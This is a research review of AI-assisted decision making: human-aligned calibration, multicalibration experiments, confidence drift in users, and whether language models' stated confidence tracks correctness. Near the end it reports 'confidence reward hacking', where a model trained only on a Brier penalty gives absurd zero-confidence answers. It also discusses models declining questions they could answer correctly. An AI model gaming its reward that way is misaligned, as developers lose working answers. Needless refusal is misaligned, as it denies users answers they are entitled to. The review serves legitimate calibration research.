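Real scores are never perfectly aligned, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also defined an approximate version. Scores are $\alpha$-aligned if no reversal exceeds $\alpha$ after setting aside at most a share $\alpha/2$ of the cases at each level of the user's confidence. Some monotone policy then comes close to the best possible one, losing at most $2.5\alpha$ if a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the loss is at most five percentage points. The guarantee is useless for large reversals. The largest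 reversal in the example is 40 points, and with $\alpha = 0.4$ the bound is 100 points, although the doctor actually loses five.

Like AUROC, alignment depends only on the order of the scores, so aligned scores may be badly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore recommend human-aligned calibration, which requires scores to be calibrated as well as aligned with the user's confidence.

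One way to get both is multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of several groups and not only overall. In fairness research the groups might be men and women, or patients of different ages. Here they are the cases in which the user has low confidence, those in which the user has high confidence, and so on. Perfect multicalibration means that

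$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) = b \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and } b.$$

A score of 60% then means a 60% chance of a yes, whatever the user thought beforehand. That chance depends only on the score, so it cannot fall when the score or the user's confidence rises, which is what alignment requires. If every score is only within $\alpha/2$ of the true chance at each level of the user's confidence, the chance can fall by at most $\alpha$, because two errors in opposite directions can add up to that much.

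To multicalibrate the network in the example, an engineer would group past patients by the doctor's confidence and recalibrate each group separately. When the doctor's confidence was low, a score of 40% would become 60% and a score of 60% would become 30%. When it was high, the same scores would become 20% and 90%. A doctor who then answered "fracture" whenever the new score was above 50% would be right 75% of the time.

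To multicalibrate its scores against the doctor's confidence, the system must ask for that confidence before it displays a score, and it needs enough past cases at every confidence level. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many cases. The doctor's role also changes, because the new score already includes the doctor's judgment and the best policy is to follow it despite any doubts. A doctor who sees 60% and marks it down because the wrist isn't swollen counts the lack of swelling twice, the same kind of mistake that Kong and colleagues analysed. Multicalibration guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but not that the user will choose it over other monotone policies.

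### Alignment in four existing tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, using 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. They sorted the predictions by the participant's initial confidence and the AI's score, then checked whether the share of yes outcomes rose with both. In the city identification task, it did with only one reversal. The census task had the most serious reversals, the largest being 30 percentage points.

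Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then measured how well different confidences separated yes cases from no cases, on the same scale as AUROC. After seeing the AI's scores, participants did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, the best-aligned of the four. The researchers take this as support for their theory.

The other tasks fit less well. On the census task, which had the worst alignment, participants ended up almost level with the AI (79.9% against 80.0%). On the art task, where the largest reversal was only 6 points, they ended up well behind it (82.0% against 86.7%). The two tasks also differ in ways other than alignment, including how much better the AI was than the participants initially. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that a comparison across tasks cannot show whether better alignment would improve decisions within one task, and they call for an experiment.

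### A card game with adjustable alignment

For *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 703 people to play an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the player had to guess its colour. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the drawn card was red, and made a first guess. They then saw the AI's score and could revise both their confidence and their guess. Each correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

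The researchers ensured that the AI's scores were calibrated by assigning each score to two piles of cards, one with more red cards than the score implied and the other with fewer by the same amount. For example, a score of 54% might go with one pile that was 40% red and another that was 68% red. They told players only that the AI had seen the whole pile and might be inaccurate because of unknown errors.

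To vary alignment, the researchers changed which 21 cards the players saw. One group saw a fair sample. For a second group, the game favoured, by odds of four to one, whichever colour would move the visible share of red cards towards the AI's score. With the two piles above, these players would see about 67% red cards from the pile that was 40% red, and about 41% from the pile that was 68% red. Both piles had a score of 54%, so a player who was confident in red was usually looking at the pile with fewer red cards. This is the kind of reversal that poses a risk according to the theory. For a third group, the game moved the visible share of red cards away from the AI's score, so players' confidence exaggerated the difference between the two piles.

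A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the second group's, but with multicalibrated scores. To produce these scores, the researchers divided players' confidence into four levels and recalibrated the scores separately at each level, in five bins. They recruited 302 of the 703 people to supply the data for this correction.

| Cards shown | Average alignment error | Largest alignment error | ECE |
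|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Pushed away from the score | 0.0007 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Pulled towards the score | 0.0069 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Pulled towards the score, multicalibrated | 0.0024 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The largest alignment error is the biggest reversal between any two combinations of confidences. The average errors are tiny because they cover all the pairs of combinations that should be in order, and most of those pairs have no reversal. The table also shows that calibration has little to do with alignment. Before multicalibration, the group with the worst alignment had the lowest ECE.

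Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as good if it named the more common colour in the pile, whether or not the drawn card matched. After a bad first guess, players in the two well-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with a good one than players in the misaligned group. After a good first guess, they were 1 and 2 percentage points less likely to keep it. Multicalibration raised the share of good final guesses by about 2 percentage points after both good and bad first guesses. The evidence for that gain was strong after good first guesses and weak after bad ones.

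### Whether the card game isolates alignment

The gain of 0.15 is large, but the groups saw different cards, so alignment wasn't the only thing that varied. First guesses were about equally accurate in all the groups (66% to 68%), but players went wrong for different reasons. Pulling the visible cards towards the AI's score makes the player and the AI err together. When the pile is 40% red and the score is 54%, a player in the misaligned group sees mostly red cards and guesses red. The AI's score is also above 50%, so it can't correct the bad guess. With a fair sample, players' mistakes depend more on which cards happen to be drawn, so the AI is more likely to disagree with them.

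Comparing only games that began badly doesn't remove this difference, because the piles in those games also differ between groups. The researchers report that the AI disagreed with players' first guesses in more situations in the well-aligned groups. The gain may therefore come as much from complementary errors as from alignment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated how accurate the best monotone policy would have been in each group, and the result makes it doubtful that the theory explains the gain. If misalignment hurt players by putting the best policy out of a monotone player's reach, that accuracy should have been clearly lower in the misaligned group. It was barely lower, while the accuracy of players' actual final guesses differed more between the groups. Most of the gap must come from how players used the scores, or from which games the scores could help with, and not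 from the limit the theorem describes.

The comparison with the multicalibrated group is cleaner because both groups saw cards drawn in the same way and only the scores differed. The gain of 0.02 is the better estimate of what an engineer could achieve by aligning an existing system's scores. It may be too low for alignment in general, because the correction removed less than half of the largest reversal, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a bigger effect with finer bins or more data. The gain also doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the multicalibrated scores drew on the player's own confidence and so contained information that the original scores lacked.

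### Learning the best policy from experience

Even when a good monotone policy exists, the user has to find it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how alignment affects the speed of learning. It measures regret, the total a learner expects to lose over $T$ decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

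Without alignment, the learner can't assume that one combination of confidences reveals anything about another. With four levels of self-confidence and ten possible scores, there are 40 combinations to learn separately. If $|H|$ is the number of levels and $|B|$ the number of possible scores, then for any learner there is some situation in which regret is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}.$$

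With perfect alignment, the best policy is much simpler. For each level of self-confidence there is a threshold, and the right decision is yes whenever the score is above it. The learner has four thresholds to find instead of 40 separate answers, and each outcome helps to judge every possible threshold at that level. The researchers describe a method that always uses the threshold that would have worked best on past cases, and prove that its regret is at most of the order of

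$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot T \log T}.$$

The second bound does not depend on the number of possible scores. Replacing ten possible scores with forty would double the first bound and leave the second unchanged. When there are few enough levels of self-confidence compared with the number of decisions, the second bound does not depend on $|H|$ either.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this method on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, shuffling the cases 100 times. In all four card-game groups and three of the four tasks, it had lower regret than a method that learned every combination separately, although none of these groups or tasks was perfectly aligned. Two older methods that also assume an orderly relation between score and outcome did about equally well. All three need only a weaker kind of alignment, in which the chance of a yes rises with the score at each level of the user's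 confidence. This condition fails in the census task, the one case where the new method did not have lower regret.

In the example with four groups of patients, a higher score means a lower chance of a fracture for low-confidence patients, so no threshold works well for them. A learner who looks only for thresholds would settle on "no fracture" for all of them and stay at 70% overall, however many patients came in. Treating each group separately would require more cases, but the learner would eventually reach 75%.

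These learners are algorithms with perfect memories, so the results show how hard the problem is, not how quickly people would solve it. The results also assume that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such cases to future work, along with systems whose alignment changes over time.

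### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Alignment can change even if the AI doesn't, because the scores may influence the user's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* tested this with 270 people who predicted incomes from census data in three stages of 40 cases each, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, and this did not change significantly between stages.

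In every stage, participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it before anything else appeared. Their average confidence was closer to the AI's in the second stage than in the first, and it was still closer in the third, after the AI was removed. Confidence rose in some participants who had been less confident than the AI and fell in some who had been more confident.

The AI's role made no detectable difference. It advised some participants, worked with others as an equal partner, and made the decisions while the rest watched. The gap between a participant's average confidence and the AI's shrank more without feedback, falling by 0.53 standard deviations in the second stage and remaining 0.41 smaller in the third. When participants learned after each case whether they had been right, the reductions were 0.32 and 0.18, and the third-stage reduction was no longer statistically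 significant.

In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so any drift towards its level made their calibration worse. For the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, drifting towards its level improved calibration. Before the AI appeared, more confident participants were also slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.06 and then 0.03, neither of which differed significantly from zero. This is weak evidence that the AI harmed the link between confidence and accuracy, because the correlation was small to begin with and a drop of that size could be due to chance.

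The practical harm of poor calibration was clearest when the AI was an equal partner and the more confident of the two decided each case. This rule works only if confidence reflects accuracy. If a person who is right 64% of the time is as confident as an AI that is right 80% of the time, the rule will often select the less accurate partner. In this condition, participants with worse calibration had clearly lower joint accuracy (a correlation of −0.43).

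The experiment had no control group without the AI, so practice might explain part of the change. But in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in themselves during the task than people who got none. This is evidence that advice affects self-confidence, although it doesn't show that people move towards the AI's level of confidence.

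*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) provides that missing test. Its 300 novice participants estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed an immature type that can indicate cancer. They first practised on 100 images with the right answers, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they worked without the AI or any feedback. Everyone had the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but how its predictions were displayed varied by group. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were mostly below 10% or above 90%. A third saw only the predicted type of cell.

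The novices were right about 70% of the time at first and much too sure of themselves. Only the group with the cautious display became better calibrated. Its calibration penalty, the second term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while those of the other two groups hardly changed. The groups differed only in their display, so practice can't explain the difference, and the AI's level of confidence must have influenced the novices' own.

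But the participants did not learn which images deserved more confidence. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, and an exploratory analysis found no sign that either group with probabilities had become better at telling hard images from easy ones. Participants in those two groups had adopted the AI's general level of certainty and applied it to every image.

### Why drift matters for alignment

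The theory treats the user's confidence as a separate source of information that the AI's scores can be checked against. In all these experiments, users reported their confidence in each case before seeing the AI's score for it, so that score couldn't influence their answer, though scores from earlier cases could.

In the worst case, drift could make alignment look better while decisions get worse. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example becomes highly confident about every patient. The four groups then merge into two, with scores of 40% and 60% that match their patients' chances of a fracture. The largest alignment error falls from 40 points to zero, because the doctor's confidence no longer divides the patients into groups that could contradict the score. But the doctor can now do no better than follow the network, which is right 60% of the time, while the best monotone policy before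 was right 70% of the time. An engineer who monitored only the alignment error would mistake this for progress, so they would also need to check whether the doctor's confidence still separated patients with fractures from those without.

The experiments show changes in people's average confidence, not drift that severe. A doctor who becomes ten points more confident about every patient still ranks the patients in the same order, and for one user with a stable level of confidence, alignment depends only on that order.

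A modest shift in users' stated confidence can still undo multicalibration, because the corrections depend on the level they state. In the card game, a stated confidence of 70% counted as "high" and 80% as "very high", and each level had its own corrected scores. If a player who used to say 70% started to say 80% on the same evidence, the system would apply corrections fitted to cases in which players had seen stronger evidence. Its scores could then be wrong at both levels, even though neither the AI nor the player's ability had changed. The engineer would have to refit the corrections with recent cases from people who had already been using the system. Feedback on each answer would also help, since it weakened the drift in *As Confidence Aligns*.

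## Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks correctness

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had built or checked the confidence scores before showing them to anyone. Someone who asks a language model whether two medicines are safe to take together can also ask how sure it is, but the "95%" it returns is more text from the same system, and nobody has compared it with a record of past answers. In the tests by Hayes and colleagues, stated confidence was not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

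### Three ways to get a confidence score

One way to get a confidence score is to use token probabilities. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the model must choose option 1, 2, 3 or 4, the probability of the digit it picks can serve as the score. Free text is harder to score because the model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even if it gives almost no probability to any other city.

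Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven replies out of ten name the same city, the score is 70%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups replies by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups, which gives the uncertainty across all the answers rather than the confidence in one. Asking repeatedly takes several times as much computing as asking once, and it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, as it may with a popular misconception it has absorbed.

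The easiest way to find out how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask it, in words or as a number. An outside user can do this, or can ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Token probabilities are available only to someone with access to the model itself or whose provider releases them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* that many deployed systems do not make them available.

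Early results suggested that language models can give well-calibrated confidence scores. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence score. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models fine-tuned with human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Yona, Geva and Matias cite both papers as evidence of good calibration in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), but caution that such scores may still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, like those of system A in the earlier example.

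### Answer first, then commit or abstain

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what stated confidence predicts. Each model first answered a question. In a separate request, it received the question and its answer again and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In a third request, it either committed to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user, or abstained. The rating request did not mention this choice, so the prospect of abstaining couldn't influence the rating.

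Four models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Some questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran turned into multiple choice with four options. Others came from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated confidence with one between 0.51 and 0.68. (This leaves out the numbers that Gemma 4 gave on MMLU-Pro, because more than 98% of them were 100.)

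The table shows the AUROCs on SimpleQA for the ten-step scale and for token probabilities. The "commitment" columns show how well each score separated the answers the model later committed to from those it withheld.

| Model | Stated: correctness | Stated: commitment | Token: correctness | Token: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
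| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

These results are consistent with Tian's, because raw token probabilities can be worse calibrated than stated confidence and still rank answers better. Kumaran corrected the token probabilities with temperature scaling, using temperatures from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities must have been far too extreme. With two options, a raw probability of 99% becomes 75% at GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1.

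Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs the decision–truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

On the ten-step scale, the gap was positive for every model on both sets of questions, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was not reliably different from zero on average, although the table shows clear gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. The request to commit or abstain included a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the pattern of gaps stayed the same.

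### Whether evidence alone could explain the gap

If stated confidence predicts which answers a model commits to better than it predicts which are right, that gap does not by itself prove that the confidence reflects anything other than the chance of being right. Suppose a model states 90% for 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 50% for another 50, of which 25 are right. It commits to every answer rated 90% and withholds the rest. Its stated confidence then has an AUROC of 1 for commitment but only 0.60 for correctness. The gap is 0.40 because the rating fully determines whether the model commits to an answer but is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

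Kumaran tested the rival explanation that stated confidence is just a noisy copy of the evidence in the token probabilities. For each model and set of questions, he fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token confidence, then subtracted that prediction from the stated confidence. If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model stated 90%, the remainder is 20 percentage points. Kumaran argues that if the rival explanation were right, the remainder would be random error and would predict neither correctness nor commitment.

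After Kumaran removed from stated confidence what it shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64 on the ten-step scale, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When he instead removed from token probabilities what they shared with stated confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63). He concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's commitment to its answer.

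The test rules out only the version of the rival reading in which the error arises when the model produces its rating and doesn't affect the later choice. The remainder should be unrelated to commitment only in that case. A model might instead overrate its answers on familiar topics. It would then state high confidence in those answers and also commit to them, even if familiarity had little to do with being right. The remainder would predict commitment but not correctness, as Kumaran found. Stated confidence would still be an estimate of correctness, but a poor one that the model also acts on.

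A language model's stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness for users, whether it is a poor estimate of correctness or a measure of something else. An engineer who wants to improve the number would need to know which it is, because a poor estimate needs better evidence, while a measure of something else needs a different target.

Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but its AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66. Kumaran then isolated a pattern of activity associated with high stated confidence but not with high token probability. Pushing the model's activity away from this pattern during the final choice made the model abstain more often. So something connected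 with stated confidence affects the choice, but a mistaken estimate of correctness could have the same effect.

### Models that reason before they answer

The gap also appeared in four models that write out their reasoning first: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B. Kumaran gave them four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, whose very difficult questions they had to answer in free text. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16.

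Token probabilities lost their advantage, however. Kumaran could compute them for seven of the combinations, and stated confidence ranked answers better in four of those. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. A reasoning model's reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's probability is close to 100% however doubtful the reasoning was. Kumaran tried to avoid this on two sets of questions by measuring the probabilities when 95% of the reasoning was complete. Asking a reasoning model how confident it is may therefore work as well as using token probabilities.

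The evidence that stated confidence reflects commitment is also weaker for these models. The residual analysis depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence, and here they were not. The models' input also included their own reasoning, both when they rated their confidence and when they chose whether to commit. A phrase such as "I'm not certain" in that reasoning could have both lowered the rating and made the model less likely to commit, whether or not the doubt was justified.

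### How far stated and internal confidence diverge

Zhang and colleagues (not the group that ran the income-prediction experiments) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 openly available models. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the correlation between the two across individual questions averaged only 0.135. When the researchers averaged both scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. A model's average stated confidence may therefore give some idea of how high its token probabilities generally are, but it hardly helps a user judge a single answer.

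The correlation between stated confidence and token probability is low partly because one of the two scores often barely varied. Smaller models often rated their confidence at 8 or 10 out of 10 whatever the question, and large models trained to follow instructions had token probabilities that were nearly always close to 100%. Such narrow ranges lower the correlation even if the two scores never clearly contradict each other.

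Instruction-tuned models also had worse-calibrated stated confidence than their base models, with an average ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191. Adding remarks to the prompt that expressed an attitude, such as approval or criticism, raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues do not treat token probabilities as the truth, so a low correlation between the two scores doesn't show which is wrong. Kumaran's results suggest that, for models that answer without reasoning, the error is mainly in the stated confidence.

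### Confidence as a cause of abstention

A model's confidence might cause it to abstain or merely accompany that choice. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options, then the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. Its token confidence in the first round predicted when it would decline in the second, and this effect was about ten times as strong as that of the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its token confidence was about 77%, though the switch was gradual. In all four models they studied, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at identifying wrong answers.

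To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues identified the pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model was choosing. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

This shows that the pattern controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in being right. The researchers defined "high confidence" by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to declining. The pattern may therefore include a general preference for answering, and adding that preference would reduce abstention even if the model's estimate of its own accuracy stayed the same.

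### What abstaining costs

A developer can set a threshold on any confidence score and have the system reply "I don't know" below it. A user can try something similar by telling the model to answer only if it is, say, 80% sure. Kumaran and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but the effect depended on the wording. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%. When the researchers tested 20 paraphrases, 13 led Gemma 3 to decline more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

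Declining to answer avoids errors but also withholds correct answers. When GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 questions, it got 637 right and 363 wrong. When it could decline, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and declined the other 566. This cut its errors by 63% and its correct answers by 53%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

Yona and colleagues estimate how many right answers a model must discard to reduce its errors, using a simulated model that is wrong on 25% of questions. Its confidence scores are well calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.71, which the researchers consider typical for factual questions. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. On 1,000 questions, its errors would fall from 250 to 50 and its right answers from 750 to 360, and it would leave the other 590 questions unanswered.

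The 5% seems to be a share of all questions asked, because a calculation with a similar spread of calibrated scores gives 52% only on that reading. Of the 410 answers the user still gets, 50 (12%) are wrong. With the same spread of scores, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding more than four fifths of the correct answers.

The model would discard fewer right answers if its confidence scores discriminated better between right and wrong ones. Yona and colleagues calculate that it would discard about 28% of its right answers if the AUROC were 0.85, and less than 5% only if the AUROC were at least 0.95. The published results they review mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, including an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy. Hayes and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.61 for stated confidence in their tests. At that level, the model would have to discard about two thirds of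 its right answers, if right and wrong answers each have bell-shaped distributions of scores.

Calibrating the scores doesn't reduce this loss, because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Yona and colleagues therefore suggest that models give doubtful answers with an honest indication of doubt instead of withholding them.

### How often models guess

Whether a model abstains also depends on what its developers reward. Hu and colleagues point out that tests that mark answers only as right or wrong encourage guessing, since "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. But they note that a model trained to say "I don't know" may decline questions it could answer correctly.

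Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in *AA-Omniscience*. It is meant to measure both how much models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. Each model gets a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a guess gains points on average only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

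A test designer can encourage caution by raising the penalty for wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Kalai and colleagues in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. If $t$ is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

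Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59% at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rate in the firm's *All evaluations* is 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

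A low rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are more reliable. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Model N | 20 | 4 | 76 | 5% | 17% |

Model M guesses far more often when it lacks the correct answer, but the answers it gives are slightly less likely to be wrong. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still achieve a low rate by declining most questions. That may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the firm's list, at 8%.

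The rate also differs from calibration because it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model that guesses on every question it can't answer has a rate of 100%. But if it gives each guess a confidence of 20% and one guess in five is right, those scores are perfectly calibrated, and a user who sees them knows to be careful. A model with a rate of 4% may still state 99% confidence in every answer it gives, including the wrong ones.

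### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$ along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

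$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model, like Brier's forecasters, does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

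A model that honestly states its probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$, so it also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Choosing an answer with a 20% chance of being right instead of one with a 70% chance would lower the average reward from 0.49 to 0.04, even if the model states its confidence honestly.

This second property disappears if the reward is only the Brier penalty. A model that states its true probability $p$ of being correct earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.21 when $p$ is 70%. A model that gives an absurd answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets.

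Keeping the point for a right answer prevents this only if the penalty isn't too large. With the penalty multiplied by $k$, an honest model earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

If $k$ is 2, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The model would then do better to give an absurd answer to any question it is more likely than not to get wrong. Tan and colleagues show that the reward avoids this problem only for $k$ up to 1, so the version Damani and colleagues chose has the largest penalty that avoids it.

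Their experiments mostly support this. On questions about short passages, training with the doubled penalty gave lower accuracy than training for correctness alone: 53% instead of 63% on easy questions, 23% instead of 43% on medium ones, and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones. The relative loss was largest on the hard questions, where the model could gain the most reward by giving up. With $k = 1$, accuracy was about the same as with training for correctness alone. But the doubled penalty did no visible harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so the theory doesn't predict how much damage a bad reward will do.

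### Calibration inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

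| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

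Training for correctness alone left stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point but reduced average calibration error to three points. It also raised the AUROC to 0.69, which recalibrating the old scores could not have done. The new scores did slightly better than those from a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first was right.

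Outside the training domain, the model kept its improvement in discrimination, but its calibration worsened. Its ECE of 0.21 was about half that of the model trained only for correctness, but its scores were still off by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question when at most one could be right. Xiao's and Hayes's separate predictors had a similar problem in new settings, where a short record of marked answers was enough to recalibrate them. The same remedy should work here, but the user or provider would need such a record for each new subject.

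The advantage over a separate predictor was less clear in mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, the model had an AUROC of 0.67 on similar problems, compared with 0.78 for the separate predictor. Both had an ECE of 0.10. An extra stage of training on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty raised the model's AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

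The model trained with the Brier penalty also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so Damani and colleagues checked how much of the improvement came from the analysis. Without it, the model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore had a much larger effect than the instructions, so asking an ordinary model to think carefully about its uncertainty is unlikely to improve its calibration much.

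More recently, Tan and colleagues designed a family of safe rewards that punish overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees, and the trained models mostly leaned towards one or the other as expected. A developer could use such rewards to make a medical system err towards caution. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same combination of correctness and Brier penalty, but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, not only at the end.

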